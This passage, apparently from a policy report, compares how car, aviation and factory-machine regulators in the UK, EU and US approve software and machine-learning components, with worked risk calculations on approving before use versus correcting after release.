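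Approval is harder to apply to software that changes every few weeks. Under UN rules, a carmaker must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and if it does, the authority must review the update before release. This review could catch a faulty update like the one that made Waymo's taxis drive past school buses. It could also delay a fix like Waymo's, which the company installed across its fleet in under two weeks.

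### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second step to type approval, in which the government decides whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. A named company then becomes responsible for how the car drives. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, the business that runs the service also needs an operator's licence.

The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of average drivers. But nobody records a separate crash rate for careful drivers, so the government will have to estimate one or judge cars' behaviour in other ways.

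Two further provisions address problems that have arisen in America. Giving the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime. The government can also reserve marketing terms for authorised cars, so that companies cannot suggest that a Level 2 car drives itself. The government planned to allow small commercial pilot projects from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, there is little evidence of how strict enforcement will be.

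### How rare must a failure be in an aircraft?

Aviation regulators set the acceptable probability of a failure based on how bad its consequences would be. The last column gives the usual software level under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
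| Major | Much more work, perhaps minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The Qantas 72 upset had happened once in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. This rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure but 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

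The regulatory system depends on rating the severity of each failure correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on one angle-of-attack sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule on single failures would have prohibited the design.

These probabilities suit valves and computers, which wear out or break at measurable rates. A programming error, however, is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software. It requires more thorough work as the severity of a possible failure rises, with 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

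One level A objective requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Take the rule

if (on ground) AND (speed above 70 knots) then allow reverse thrust

Three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. If a programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the tests would reveal it.

A neural network's program consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with very few branching decisions, so a handful of images might satisfy DO-178C's coverage objective without showing whether the network can find a runway in haze. A reviewer also cannot trace the network's weights to requirements, as the standard expects. DO-178C can still help show that the aircraft's computer runs the network as its developers intended, but it has no good method for showing that they trained the right network.

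### Which learned functions may fly now?

EASA has gone furthest in writing general rules. In November 2025, after several years of guidance papers, it proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal mainly covers learned components that assist or work with people, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In its roadmap, the FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and learning from them. Without a general standard, an applicant has to agree with the regulator on what evidence it will accept for each project.

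A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has been working since 2019 on a process for developing learned components. Its document, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The draft covers networks that stop learning before they enter service. To have the same standing as DO-178C, the document would have to be published, and regulators would have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

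No regulator appears to have certified a neural network to control a large airliner. For now, airlines can use learned software where a wrong answer cannot directly endanger a flight, for example to predict which parts will need maintenance. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a partial exception, but its advice comes from a fixed table that engineers can inspect entry by entry. Many small drones use neural networks to avoid obstacles, and those in the lowest-risk category do not need the kind of certification an airliner does. Experimental aircraft can also carry learned controllers, as NASA's F-15B did.

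### Rules for factory machines

A new edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its fences, software and gripper, which can make a safe arm dangerous. The new edition includes limits on how hard a robot may press or hit a person, which were previously in a separate document, and states more precisely how reliable each safety function must be.

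A common requirement for such functions, called performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This works for a gate switch, but a network that detects people can miss someone who is crouching even if its electronics rarely fail. The standard is voluntary, but makers often use it to show that they meet the law.

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a directive from 2006. Makers will still assess most machines themselves. But an independent body will have to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the maker has followed every relevant standard. The same applies to such systems built into a machine.

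If a neural network selects where a robot arm grips a parcel, while conventional code limits the arm's speed and stops it when a light beam is broken, the network performs no safety function and does not trigger the outside examination. A network that detects people and determines when the arm stops does perform a safety function, and an independent body has to examine it before sale if its behaviour counts as self-evolving.

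A network that keeps learning in the factory is obviously "self-evolving", but the term should be clearer about networks that stop learning before delivery, as most do. Although it is an odd description of a component whose weights no longer change, excluding these networks would leave out most of the learned components that companies are likely to sell. Given this uncertainty, a cautious maker would ask for the examination.

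Under the regulation, a machine that learns must also stay within the limits set in its risk assessment after delivery, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. These data could help investigators, because injury records usually contain no information about the controller.

The EU's AI Act was due to add requirements for many of these safety components in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest. In the negotiations that followed, lawmakers backed applying the requirements to machinery through machinery law rather than directly through the Act, which already treats cars and aircraft this way. On either timetable, the Machinery Regulation will apply first, so makers cannot use the AI Act's delay to justify postponing the outside examination.

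In the United States, the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots. It relies on employers' general duties to guard machines and remove recognised hazards. A company can therefore install a safety component that uses machine learning in a factory without asking OSHA first, though inspectors may act against an unsafe workplace.

### Should regulators approve first or correct later?

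The case for approval before use is that it can prevent the first injury and makes someone other than the seller examine the evidence. Even without crash data, a reviewer of Waymo's software for handling school buses might have asked what a taxi would do after stopping for a bus. Fixing problems after release can also be slow. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's performance in poor visibility had led to no known recall after more than two years.

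Approved designs can still be unsafe if the examination was flawed. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own staff to check the company's work when it approved the 737 MAX. The speed probes on Air France 447 had passed tests stricter than the rules required. In both cases, regulators and manufacturers made the same mistaken assumptions, about how pilots would react in the first case and what ice crystals were like in the second, so more paperwork based on those assumptions would probably not have helped.

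Supporters of correcting faults after release argue that many faults appear only on real roads, that software can be repaired quickly, and that people are also harmed by delay. Waymo's figures imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. At four million miles a week, keeping the taxis off the road for a year would mean roughly 650 more injury crashes, if the comparison is right and people drove those miles instead.

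This is a strong argument for keeping Waymo's taxis on the road, but it is weaker for a new company's car, because Waymo's evidence comes from driving that has already happened. Suppose a regulator thinks a new car is equally likely to prevent three injury crashes per million miles or to cause three more. Approval would take as long as the fleet needs to drive 100 million miles. Releasing the car now would prevent

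0.5 × 3 × 100 = 150

crashes on average. If the regulator would detect a bad car and withdraw it after ten million miles, early release would also cause 0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15 crashes on average, which is a good trade. If nobody noticed the problem for 100 million miles, it would cause 150, and the advantage would disappear.

Early release therefore depends on detecting failures quickly, which the American system is weak at because most companies don't report their mileage. NHTSA's 2025 letter to Zoox shows that the agency can demand this data. Demanding it from every driverless fleet would strengthen the case for early release more than removing the brake pedal rule would.

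This calculation also explains why aviation is stricter. An unsafe self-driving taxi will usually have many small crashes, whereas the first fatal crash of the 737 MAX killed 189 people. After that crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The analysis became public at a congressional hearing in 2019. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, but the second crash came before the repair was finished, less than five months after the first.

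With cars, a regulator can examine the main evidence first, then allow a small fleet and let it grow as results come in, much as NHTSA is doing with Zoox. This approach limits how many people an undetected fault can hurt, though it is harder to arrange for airliners. A small fleet will meet few rare hazards, so before allowing more cars the regulator needs evidence besides the absence of accidents, such as tests of situations the fleet has not yet met.
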